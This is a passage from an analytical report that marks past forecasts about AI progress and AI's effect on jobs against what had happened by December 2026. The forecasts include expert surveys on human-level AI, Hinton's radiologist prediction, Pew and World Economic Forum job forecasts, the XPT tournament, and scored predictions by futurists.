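Within weeks of the results coming out, some readers thought they had found a mistake in the researchers' forecasts. VentureBeat (2017) wrote that 1,634 experts had expected AI to beat a human at Go by 2027, and that Google had done it ten years early. It cited the forecast as evidence that AI was developing faster than anyone had predicted.

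The article got almost every part of this wrong. Its figure of 1,634 is the number of people Grace and colleagues invited, of whom 352 replied and 42 considered the Go task. They answered in May and June 2016, not in 2015, so AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol. They were told that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life. They were then asked when a program could beat the best players after no more practice than a person gets, about 2,000 times less than AlphaGo had. Their combined median was 17.6 years, or about 2034. The year 2027 was the survey's estimate for truck driving.

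The article also credited Cornell University, probably because Cornell hosted the online archive where the paper appeared. A reader who judged the claim from this article would have concluded that the experts were far off, but they had made no such forecast, and the date they did give has not yet arrived.

### How the date for human-level AI moved

Other teams have repeated the question about human-level AI, though not always with the same definition.

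| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Date for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2026 | Nearly all useful non-physical work, better than nine in ten professionals and at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

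*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the 2019 survey. Its definition was easier to meet than the 2016 one, so the unchanged date may hide a slight move towards pessimism. The team also asked people from the 2016 survey to forecast again under the original definition, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. The group's forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group is small enough that the change could be due to chance, but it came in years when language models were improving quickly. The researchers had become more optimistic about particular tasks. Those new to the survey in 2019 expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 when the 2016 answers were recalculated by the same method.

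*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the forecast date moved most between summer 2022 and October 2023, when it came forward by 13 years. It had shifted by only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The researchers surveyed had better access than the public to the work behind it, but most of them seem to have changed their minds only after its release. Even then, their dates for 15 of 18 smaller tasks were later than the dates from 2016.

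The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, up from 738 the year before, and drew on six publication venues instead of two. That does not explain the shift, because people from the new venues gave similar answers to people from the old ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, warns that all these surveys may still include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The wording of the questions also mattered as much as ever. In 2023, answers to the year question put human-level AI 17 years away and answers to the probability question put it 34 years away, a bigger gap than the 13-year shift.

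The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the newest date, 2050, based on a panel's answers from April and May 2026. This is hard to compare with the earlier date of 2047 because the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and it was forecasting the year when most of its members would agree that such AI exists. The date also assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the comparable date is roughly 2057, even though the definition leaves out physical work.

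The panel still seems too cautious about software. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) writes that AI experts' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026 were generally too slow.

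### The marks

The dates below are the 2016 survey's combined medians, which average the answers to the two kinds of question. A date counts as right if the event happened within two years of it.

| Claim | Source | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translates like an untrained bilingual | 42 respondents | Around 2024 | Done by 2024 | Right |
| Transcribes noisy, accented speech | 33 respondents | Around 2024 | Done in 2022 | Right |
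| Writes a good school history essay | 42 respondents | Around 2026 | Done in 2023 | Too late |
| Writes simple Python code | 36 respondents | Around 2024 | Done in 2021 | Too late |
| Matches the best Putnam entrants | 45 respondents | Around 2050 | Done in 2025 | Too late |
| Beats testers at all Atari games | 38 respondents | Around 2025 | Done in 2020 on the standard 57 | Too late |
| Plays poker well enough to win the World Series | 37 respondents | Around 2020 | Done in 2019 | Right |
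| Beats the best StarCraft II players from video | 24 respondents | Around 2022 | Not shown | Too early, unless a laboratory could do it in a year |
| Beats the best Go players with human-sized training | 42 respondents | Around 2034 | Not shown | Open |
| Folds laundry like a shop worker | 30 respondents | Around 2022 | Robots are still slower | Too early |
| Assembles any LEGO set | 35 respondents | Late 2024 | Not shown | Too early, by a narrow margin |
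| Outruns the fastest people over 5 kilometres | 28 respondents | Around 2028 | A robot ran faster than record pace in April 2026 | Right |
| Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2016 survey | 2061 | Not yet | Open |

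## Forecasts that AI would take over jobs

The machine-learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey expected machines to be able to do every task many decades before they could do every job. Public forecasts often ignored that gap and predicted the end of jobs because AI could do, or soon would do, a task they involved. An employer can do without a worker only if a machine does the whole job with little supervision, so a forecast of job losses is also a forecast of autonomy. Job losses also depend on how much more of a service people buy when it gets cheaper, which has little to do with AI.

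### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, made the best-known forecast of this kind. At a conference in Toronto in late 2016, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The New Republic also quotes a sentence that many retellings leave out: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." He therefore gave two deadlines, late 2021 and late 2026.

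The economist Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two leading AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. Gans says Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would do the diagnosis, but not to give advice about training radiologists. Whether Hinton was right depends on how accurately AI reads scans, whether it reads them without a doctor, and whether hospitals need fewer radiologists.

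For most of the decade, a typical AI product for reading scans could do only one task, such as looking for lung nodules on a chest scan. A radiologist would have needed dozens of such programs to cover even a modest part of a day's work, according to an article by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes.

Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou took a broader approach in *RADAR*, which *Science* published in September 2026. Their model covers 146 findings. It learned from more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and the reports doctors had already written about them, so nobody had to label the images by hand. Matching a whole scan with a whole report had worked badly because small abnormalities got lost among the organs. The team therefore copied radiologists, who check one organ at a time. The model divides each scan into organs and learns to match each organ with the sentences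 about it. For a new scan, it compares each organ with a description of a disease and a description of its absence, then scores the finding by which fits better.

新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports the results. The model's average AUC, the same ranking measure that Wang's group used for breast cancer slides, was 0.913 in internal tests and about 0.895 at eight other hospitals. In a reading test against 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, the model was more accurate on average than 23 of them. The three who did better were senior doctors.

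This is strong evidence, but only for 146 findings on one kind of scan of one part of the body, and it came only two months before Hinton's later deadline. Averages can also hide unusual errors. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, told Smithsonian Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable overall will make some mistakes that people would not. On accuracy, Hinton's five-year forecast was too early, and his ten-year forecast was partly right.

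### Why hospitals still need radiologists

AI almost never reads scans without a doctor. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in the United States, Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology by 2025, nearly all of them to assist a doctor. Europe has gone slightly further. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit got a program certified there that reports on healthy chest X-rays by itself and leaves the rest to radiologists.

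Regulation and insurance explain part of this. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because a single fault could harm many patients at once. But regulation can't explain most of the ten years, because until recently there was no general program for reading scans that regulators could have blocked.

The doctors who helped develop RADAR don't want to hand their work over to it either. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Hangzhou hospital, told 新智元 that junior doctors write reports of nearly senior quality with the AI's help and fall back to their old level without it. She wants doctors to read each scan first and use the AI as a check. Bainbridge described the same loss of skill in plant operators in 1983.

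Demand for radiologists has grown. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% in ten years, that there were 7,469 job openings in May 2026, and that average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, but growth at one famous hospital is weak evidence of growth at others.

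Some figures in this debate are weaker evidence than they look. News stories often cite a projected 26% rise in the number of radiologists over 30 years, but that is a forecast of supply. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists around San Francisco, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton made no forecast about them.

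A rough calculation shows why faster reading did not reduce the number of jobs. Let s be the number of scans relative to an earlier year, r the share of a radiologist's time that goes on reading, and c the fraction of reading time that AI saves:

radiologists needed, relative to the earlier year = s × (1 − r × c)

Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, diagnosis takes up about a third of a radiologist's time, and RADAR cut reading time by 30.7% in its test. Together, these figures imply a need for about 12% more radiologists (1.25 × (1 − 0.33 × 0.307) ≈ 1.12). If AI did all the reading unchecked, the ratio would be about 0.83, or 17% fewer radiologists. The inputs come from different places, and the formula assumes that radiologists' other work grows in step with the number of scans. Still, the estimate suggests that Hinton's advice would have been wrong even if his prediction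 about reading had come true on time.

Hinton has changed his account several times. An opinion piece on the radiology news site AuntMinnie quotes him in 2023 as saying he was "off by a factor of two", which would have put the date in 2026. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. By then he expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

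*The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) quotes a fuller explanation from June 2026, when Hinton called his forecast "way early". He said he had not foreseen that cheaper readings would lead hospitals to do more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted images. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, John Mongan, a radiologist in San Francisco, likewise says the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology.

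Hinton's point about image analysis is a fair defence of his prediction. Bolt is wrong that he predicted the profession would vanish in five years; he had said that deep learning would "do better". But the point doesn't justify his advice, which was about the whole job. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so a student who started when he spoke would have qualified during a shortage. The physician who wrote the New Republic article knew people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

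Gans goes too far in concluding that, because radiologists seemed an obvious target for AI, their survival should make people more confident about other jobs. Radiologists have a legal monopoly on the final reading, most of their work is something other than reading, and patients want more scans. Many workers have none of these protections.

### Forecasts for 2025

In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked technology experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* reports 1,896 answers, 48% yes and 52% no. The experts chose whether to take part, and Pew called the exercise a canvassing because they were not a representative sample. The report's summary also described the 48% as expecting machines to displace "significant numbers" of workers, which is a different claim, because a technology can displace many people and still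 create more jobs than it destroys.

On the evidence from hiring and payrolls, the 52% were right, although nobody has counted all the jobs that AI has created and destroyed. A large net loss should show up in hiring, but it hasn't. A University of Maryland project with the data company LinkUp covered 155 million American job advertisements from 2018 onwards. By the end of 2025 it had found no evidence that AI had depressed hiring across the economy, according to 新智元's *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026). The share of advertisements open to new graduates rose from 11.7% in late 2022 to 12.6% three years later. Advertisements don't measure employment directly, but American payrolls also grew by more than 15 million between 2014 and 2025.

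Some forecasts were right for doubtful reasons. David Clark of MIT told Pew that he did not expect "truly autonomous" devices within 12 years, and thought devices would improve services with the same level of human involvement. Waymo was running driverless taxis well before that period ended, so Clark was too cautious about the technology, but he was right that it would not yet change the job market much.

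The World Economic Forum asked about more specific events. Its March 2015 survey drew 816 responses from executives and experts in information technology, who said when they expected each of 21 "tipping points" to arrive. Its report *Deep Shift* (2015) gives the average date for each, excluding people who answered "never", and the share of people who expected it within ten years.

Of these respondents, 78.2% expected driverless cars to make up 10% of all cars on American roads by 2025. The country has roughly 280 million cars and light trucks, so 10% would be about 28 million. In 2026, Waymo and Tesla together had about 5,000 driverless cars.

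A similar share, 75.4%, expected AI to perform 30% of corporate audits by 2025. Accounting firms now use AI to search whole ledgers for odd entries, where auditors once checked samples. But people still decide what to investigate, and a human accountant signs the opinion. The forecast was too early if "performed by AI" means AI does the audit. If it means only that auditors use AI somewhere in their work, more than 30% of audits may well qualify.

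The respondents were least confident about an AI joining a company's board of directors, which 45.2% expected by 2025, but this is the one forecast that may have come true. In 2014, before the survey, the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board, though the program had no legal standing as a director. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced an AI board member with a vote.

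An AI with a seat on a board may have little autonomy, because the human directors can outvote it and remain responsible for the result. In 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. In July 2026, he said he now thought people did not really want one, because they want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions.

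### The 47% figure and the low-paid

The Forum cited *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, to support its audit forecast. The Forum said their model predicted that up to 47% of US jobs were highly likely to be computerized within 10 to 20 years. Many news stories went further and reported that robots would take nearly half of all jobs.

Frey and Osborne had estimated only whether occupations could be automated. AI researchers at a workshop helped them label 70 occupations by whether computers could do all the tasks involved. They then fitted a statistical model relating those labels to nine features of each occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it needs, and used it to give 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Those with a probability above 0.7 contained 47% of American jobs.

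The figure therefore covers jobs that computers might become able to do, "perhaps" over a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not forecast how many employers would find automation worth the cost, what regulators would allow, or how many new jobs would appear, so their figure can't be judged as a forecast of job losses. Their claim about feasibility remains open until about 2033.

Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2016 that 9% of jobs were at risk of automation. They looked at tasks instead of whole occupations. Two bookkeepers may have the same title, but if one spends half the week with clients, software that keeps the books cannot replace that person entirely. The fivefold gap between the estimates comes largely from this difference in method.

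The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), the White House's second AI report of that year, includes both numbers. It also compares the 47% figure with normal job losses. About 6% of American jobs disappear every three months as businesses shrink or close, and slightly more appear. If 47% of jobs vanished evenly over ten years, about 1.2% would disappear every three months, a fifth of the normal rate.

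The White House economists then sorted Frey and Osborne's occupations by pay and found that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31% of those paying $20 to $40, and 4% of those paying more. They expected AI to keep reducing demand for less skilled workers over the next decade, as computers had. The White House's summary of *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) was more cautious, warning that the evidence did not allow specific predictions, although it named drivers and cashiers as likely to face disruption.

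Language models have mostly reversed this pattern. They work with text and code, which take up more of the day in well-paid jobs. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) found that higher-paid occupations generally had more tasks that these models could speed up. Frey and Osborne's model gave application developers about a 4% chance of being automatable, but AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies.

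Workers exposed to AI do not necessarily lose their jobs, and the evidence on losses is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, while employment among older workers had held steady. The declines affected both well-paid software developers and lower-paid customer service staff, so they did not closely follow pay. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no average effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations up to 2024. Jensen Huang said in 2026 that the number of software engineering jobs was growing by about 10% a year, but as head of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, he has a financial interest in AI.

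White House economists made better forecasts about physical work. They expected automation to affect drivers before housecleaners, because "clean the house" is a vaguer instruction than a destination and a set of traffic rules. They also expected jobs needing manual dexterity to remain in demand. Both forecasts have held up, but they are hard to reconcile with the 83% estimate, since many low-paid jobs consist of that kind of work. The economists were also wrong to expect that creativity and judgement would keep protecting well-paid workers.

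### Tasks and whole jobs

The 2016 Stanford panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term, and to create new kinds of jobs. Radiology and most of the evidence on hiring fit this view closely. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) similarly concluded that AI is poised to take over many tasks, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software takes over one or two parts of a complex job, people spend more time on the others, as accountants did when spreadsheets took over their arithmetic. This happens only if there is enough other work to do. An employer whose customers don't want more of the service can cut staff instead.

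Call centre jobs are more exposed to automation because answering questions is most of the work, no law requires a licensed person to do it, and companies would usually prefer fewer calls. Young American customer service workers were among the groups whose employment fell in the payroll study, which is consistent with chatbots replacing some of them.

Call centres in the Philippines, a hub of the industry, have kept growing since chatbots spread. This seems to be evidence against the forecasts that AI would take over such work, although some of the new jobs may have moved there from richer countries.

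The need for people to supervise AI has also slowed its takeover of jobs. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later it was hiring people for these jobs again, after its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality.

The panel's view may hold up less well for beginners. Jones argues that AI could leave an occupation intact but remove the routine work that newcomers learn from. The fall in employment among young Americans fits that concern, but the rising share of job advertisements for graduates does not.

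### The marks

Hinton's claim has three rows because its parts had different outcomes.

| Claim | Source | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning reads scans better than radiologists | Hinton, 2016 | Late 2021, or late 2026 | One model beat 23 of 26 radiologists on abdominal CT in 2026 | Too early for 2021, right for some scans by 2026 |
| AI can read scans without a radiologist (implied) | Hinton, 2016 | Late 2026 | Only for narrow uses, such as healthy chest X-rays in Europe | Too early |
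| No need to train more radiologists | Hinton, 2016 | Late 2026 | About 10% more US radiologists than in 2016, and a shortage | Too early |
| AI displaces more jobs than it creates | 48% of Pew's 1,896 experts, 2014 | 2025 | No sign of a net loss | Too early |
| AI does not displace more jobs than it creates | 52% of the same experts | 2025 | No sign of a net loss | Right |
| Driverless cars are 10% of US cars | 78.2% of the Forum's respondents, 2015 | 2025 | About 0.002% a year later | Too early |
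| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% of the same respondents | 2025 | People still run and sign audits | Too early, unless AI assistance counts |
| An AI sits on a company's board | 45.2% of the same respondents | 2025 | Announced in Hong Kong in 2014 and Kazakhstan in 2025 | Right if an announcement counts, otherwise too early |
| Computers could do the occupations that hold 47% of US jobs | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | About 2033 | Disputed | Open for feasibility, unmarkable for job losses |
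| AI hits lower-paid work hardest | White House, 2016 | December 2026 | Language models mostly affect better-paid work | Too early, and the pattern so far is the reverse |
| Automation affects drivers before housecleaners | White House, 2016 | "Near to medium term" | Driverless taxis are in service, but general home robots are not | Right |
| AI replaces tasks rather than jobs | Stanford panel, 2016 | "Near term" | Most exposed occupations have changed but survived | Right |

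## Which sources did better

The 67 claims marked so far, including the forecasts about jobs, come from company heads, researchers, officials, pollsters and journalists. These sources differed in what they knew and what they stood to gain. Sorting the claims by source gives a rough idea of who was right more often.

### The tally

Most sources are easy to classify. Urmson counts as a company leader because he spoke for Google's project, the open letter on weapons is grouped with individual researchers, and Kevin Kelly's *Wired* article counts as press. The Stanford panel is the only expert panel. Fifteen claims have two possible marks, depending on how one reads them, and the table uses the one listed first. A claim counts as settled if it is marked "right", "too early" or "too late".

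| Source | Right | Too early | Too late | Open | Unmarkable | Right, among settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Individual researchers | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Expert panels | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Surveys | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Government reports | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 (50%) |
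| Market analysts | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Press | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| All | 20 | 25 | 6 | 13 | 3 | 20 of 51 (39%) |

Of the 31 misses, 25 were too early, including all nine misses by company leaders. Four of the six that were too late came from the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Three of those four were about writing, code or mathematics.

The order of the rows depends partly on the disputed marks. The next table gives each source's share of right claims when every disputed mark goes against it and when every one goes in its favour. It leaves out the press, which has only one settled claim.

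| Source | All disputes go against it | All disputes go its way |
|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 50% | 50% |
| Individual researchers | 44% | 60% |
| Surveys | 35% | 53% |
| Expert panels | 33% | 75% |
| Company leaders | 17% | 30% |
| Market analysts | 0% | 25% |

The Stanford panel can rank first or fourth depending on which readings one picks, so its lead in the tally means little. Company leaders and analysts take the bottom two places under every reading, but the margin is small. The highest score company leaders can get is 30%, and the lowest the panel can get is 33%.

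Leaving out one person can change a group's share of right claims more than changing any disputed mark. Musk made four of the twelve company claims, and all four were too early. Without him, the company leaders' share rises from 25% to 38%, close to that of the surveys. All three of the company leaders' right claims came from Google. Three of the researchers' four too-early claims are parts of a single remark by Hinton about radiologists, and without him the researchers' share rises to 71%.

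The categories also overlap. Ng worked for Baidu and LeCun for Facebook when they made their claims, both of which were right. Counting them as company people nearly closes the gap, with companies scoring 36% and researchers 38%. The tally therefore fits better with the narrower conclusion that people who named a year for a product usually named one that was too early. It doesn't show that people in companies knew less about AI.

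These claims are not a random sample. Musk's and Hinton's claims are included because they are famous. Thirteen of the 21 survey claims come from a single survey, and most of those are about tasks with unusually clear evidence. The two Pew rows are opposite answers to one question, so one of them had to be right. Some sources also faced easier questions. Cummings described the present, while Ford had to get a date right five years ahead.

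### Specialists and simple rules

In a much larger test of expert forecasts, published as a book in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored about 29,000 predictions by 284 specialists on subjects such as economic growth, elections and wars. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) summarizes his findings, including that the experts were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), which carries an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same.

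A similar rule, predicting "It won't happen by then," gives mixed results on the AI claims. It would have been right about seven of the eight dated company claims about cars, all except Google's hope of reaching the market by 2020. It would have been right about only four of the 12 survey tasks, because the other eight were done within about ten years. The rule beats the experts only where progress is slow, and in 2016 it was hard to know which fields those would be.

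Gardner and Tetlock think that knowing more than about what an attentive reader of a good newspaper knows adds little to political forecasts. Beyond that level, style of thinking mattered more than qualifications. The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything and often called things certain or impossible. They did worse than chance. Foxes, who drew on many kinds of evidence and said "maybe" more often, did modestly better than chance. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post on the book, reports that foxes predicted best within their own fields, while hedgehogs predicted worse in theirs than in fields they knew less well.

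Tetlock's study has two weaknesses as a guide to AI. It was mostly about politics and economics, and it gave its experts little reason to try hard. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part, so their reputations were not at stake. In a later contest in forecasting accuracy, sponsored by American intelligence agencies, 86.2% of the winning team's best combined daily forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Poor results from experts speaking casually do not show how well they could do if they tried.

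Grace and colleagues cited Tetlock's findings in their report on the 2016 survey and asked why AI researchers should be able to foresee progress at all. They answered that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but progress over longer periods has been regular in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar power, and in some areas of AI. The survey's record fits this view only partly. Its combined forecasts were within two years for four of the 11 tasks that can be checked, and of the misses, some were too early and others too late.

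Evidence that expertise doesn't help predict the date of human-level AI is older than the survey. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which Brooks cited in 2014, analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from a larger collection of 257. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, using the midpoint of any range. Sixty-two came from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and amateurs. The experts' dates were often 50 years apart. Experts' and non-experts' predictions had almost the same pattern when plotted by how many years ahead they looked, and 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar one.

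The wide spread of the experts' dates for human-level AI is good evidence that most of them were wrong. The evidence that experts were no more accurate than amateurs is weaker, because most of the dates had not arrived and the comparison was made by eye. Armstrong and Sotala's explanation is more useful than the graphs. Experts develop good judgement when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, and nobody has had that feedback on the arrival of human-level AI. Researchers do get it regularly on smaller questions, such as next year's error rate in classifying a set of photographs.

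### A tournament that included AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held over about four months in 2022, allows a direct comparison between specialists and people who are simply good at forecasting. It covered threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier contests, and 89 experts on one or more of the subjects. Participants worked in teams, had to explain their forecasts in writing and could win prizes for good explanations.

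By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about AI systems. Three of these concerned scores on different tests, and the fourth was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

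| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the specialists both expected far too little progress. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier penalty is 0.95 and the specialists' is 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have received 0.25. The specialists were less wrong on all four questions, which seems to favour expertise.

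The superforecasters came closer than the specialists on the climate questions in the same tournament. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but only AI moved quickly, so part of their advantage on AI may have been general optimism about technology.

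Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Still, the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate. This matters for the tally because a survey result is the median of many people's answers, while Hinton's and Coulom's claims were each one person's guess.

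Other contests have not confirmed that specialists do better on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest set up by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. In his follow-up for 2023, the forecasters were again too cautious, and the experts were even more cautious. In a count that year, Levermore found the 2016 survey about right overall, though too slow on text. Nearly everyone underestimated what language models would do, and the groups' ranking changed from one contest to the next.

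In the tournament, participants who did well on the short-term questions held much the same range of views on long-term risks as those who did badly, so short-term accuracy did not help identify whose long-term views to trust. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that general AI exists, and the AI specialists gave 9%, though only five of them answered. That question is still unresolved.

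### Futurists and the people who mark them

Many technology forecasts by futurists and science-fiction writers are now old enough to check. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had a small firm called Arb Research score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions. The table uses figures from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. It covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leaves out those with ambiguous results.

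| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | How technology would affect the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers were more accurate about what machines would be able to do than about what people would do with them. Hinton's forecast had the same weakness, since he was much more accurate about machines' ability to read scans than about the demand for radiologists.

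Karnofsky concludes that the record is mediocre but far from hopeless. He has an interest in that conclusion, because his argument that AI could make this the most important century in history depends on long-range forecasts being worth something. The numbers also don't reflect how easy some of the predictions were. For example, one of Heinlein's correct predictions was that there would be no time travel. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually filled in the writer's average.

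The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict when he scored the futurists listed on Wikipedia whose predictions were clear enough to mark. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. People with deep knowledge of one industry did better. Steve Yegge, an engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got 50%. But Luu says he picked this second group from memory because he recalled that they had done well, so the comparison can't show that deep knowledge was the cause.

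Kurzweil's accuracy score depends heavily on who grades him. A widely repeated claim that he was right 86% of the time was based on a list of 147 predictions, and Luu's 7% is for a version of the same list. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports an earlier exercise in which nine outside assessors rated 42% of his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true. A separate group of volunteers gave 30% of them those ratings. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as right.

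Arb's scores are less disputed, but they also depend somewhat on who does the marking. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model mark some of Asimov's predictions under nearly the same rules. It gave the same score as Arb for seven of the ten predictions that could be matched, and was generally harsher where they differed. Since a change of marker can move one man's record from 7% to 86%, a gap of 25 percentage points between researchers and company leaders is weak evidence that either group did better.

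### The press as a source

The press has only two rows in the tally because journalists mostly reported other people's forecasts. Which forecasts they chose, and how they shortened them, affected what the public thought the experts had said.

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) found that optimistic *New York Times* articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over 30 years. They studied every article the newspaper published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to rate each paragraph for relevance, for optimism or pessimism, and for particular hopes and fears. Coverage of AI rose sharply after 2009, with increases in both optimistic and pessimistic articles.

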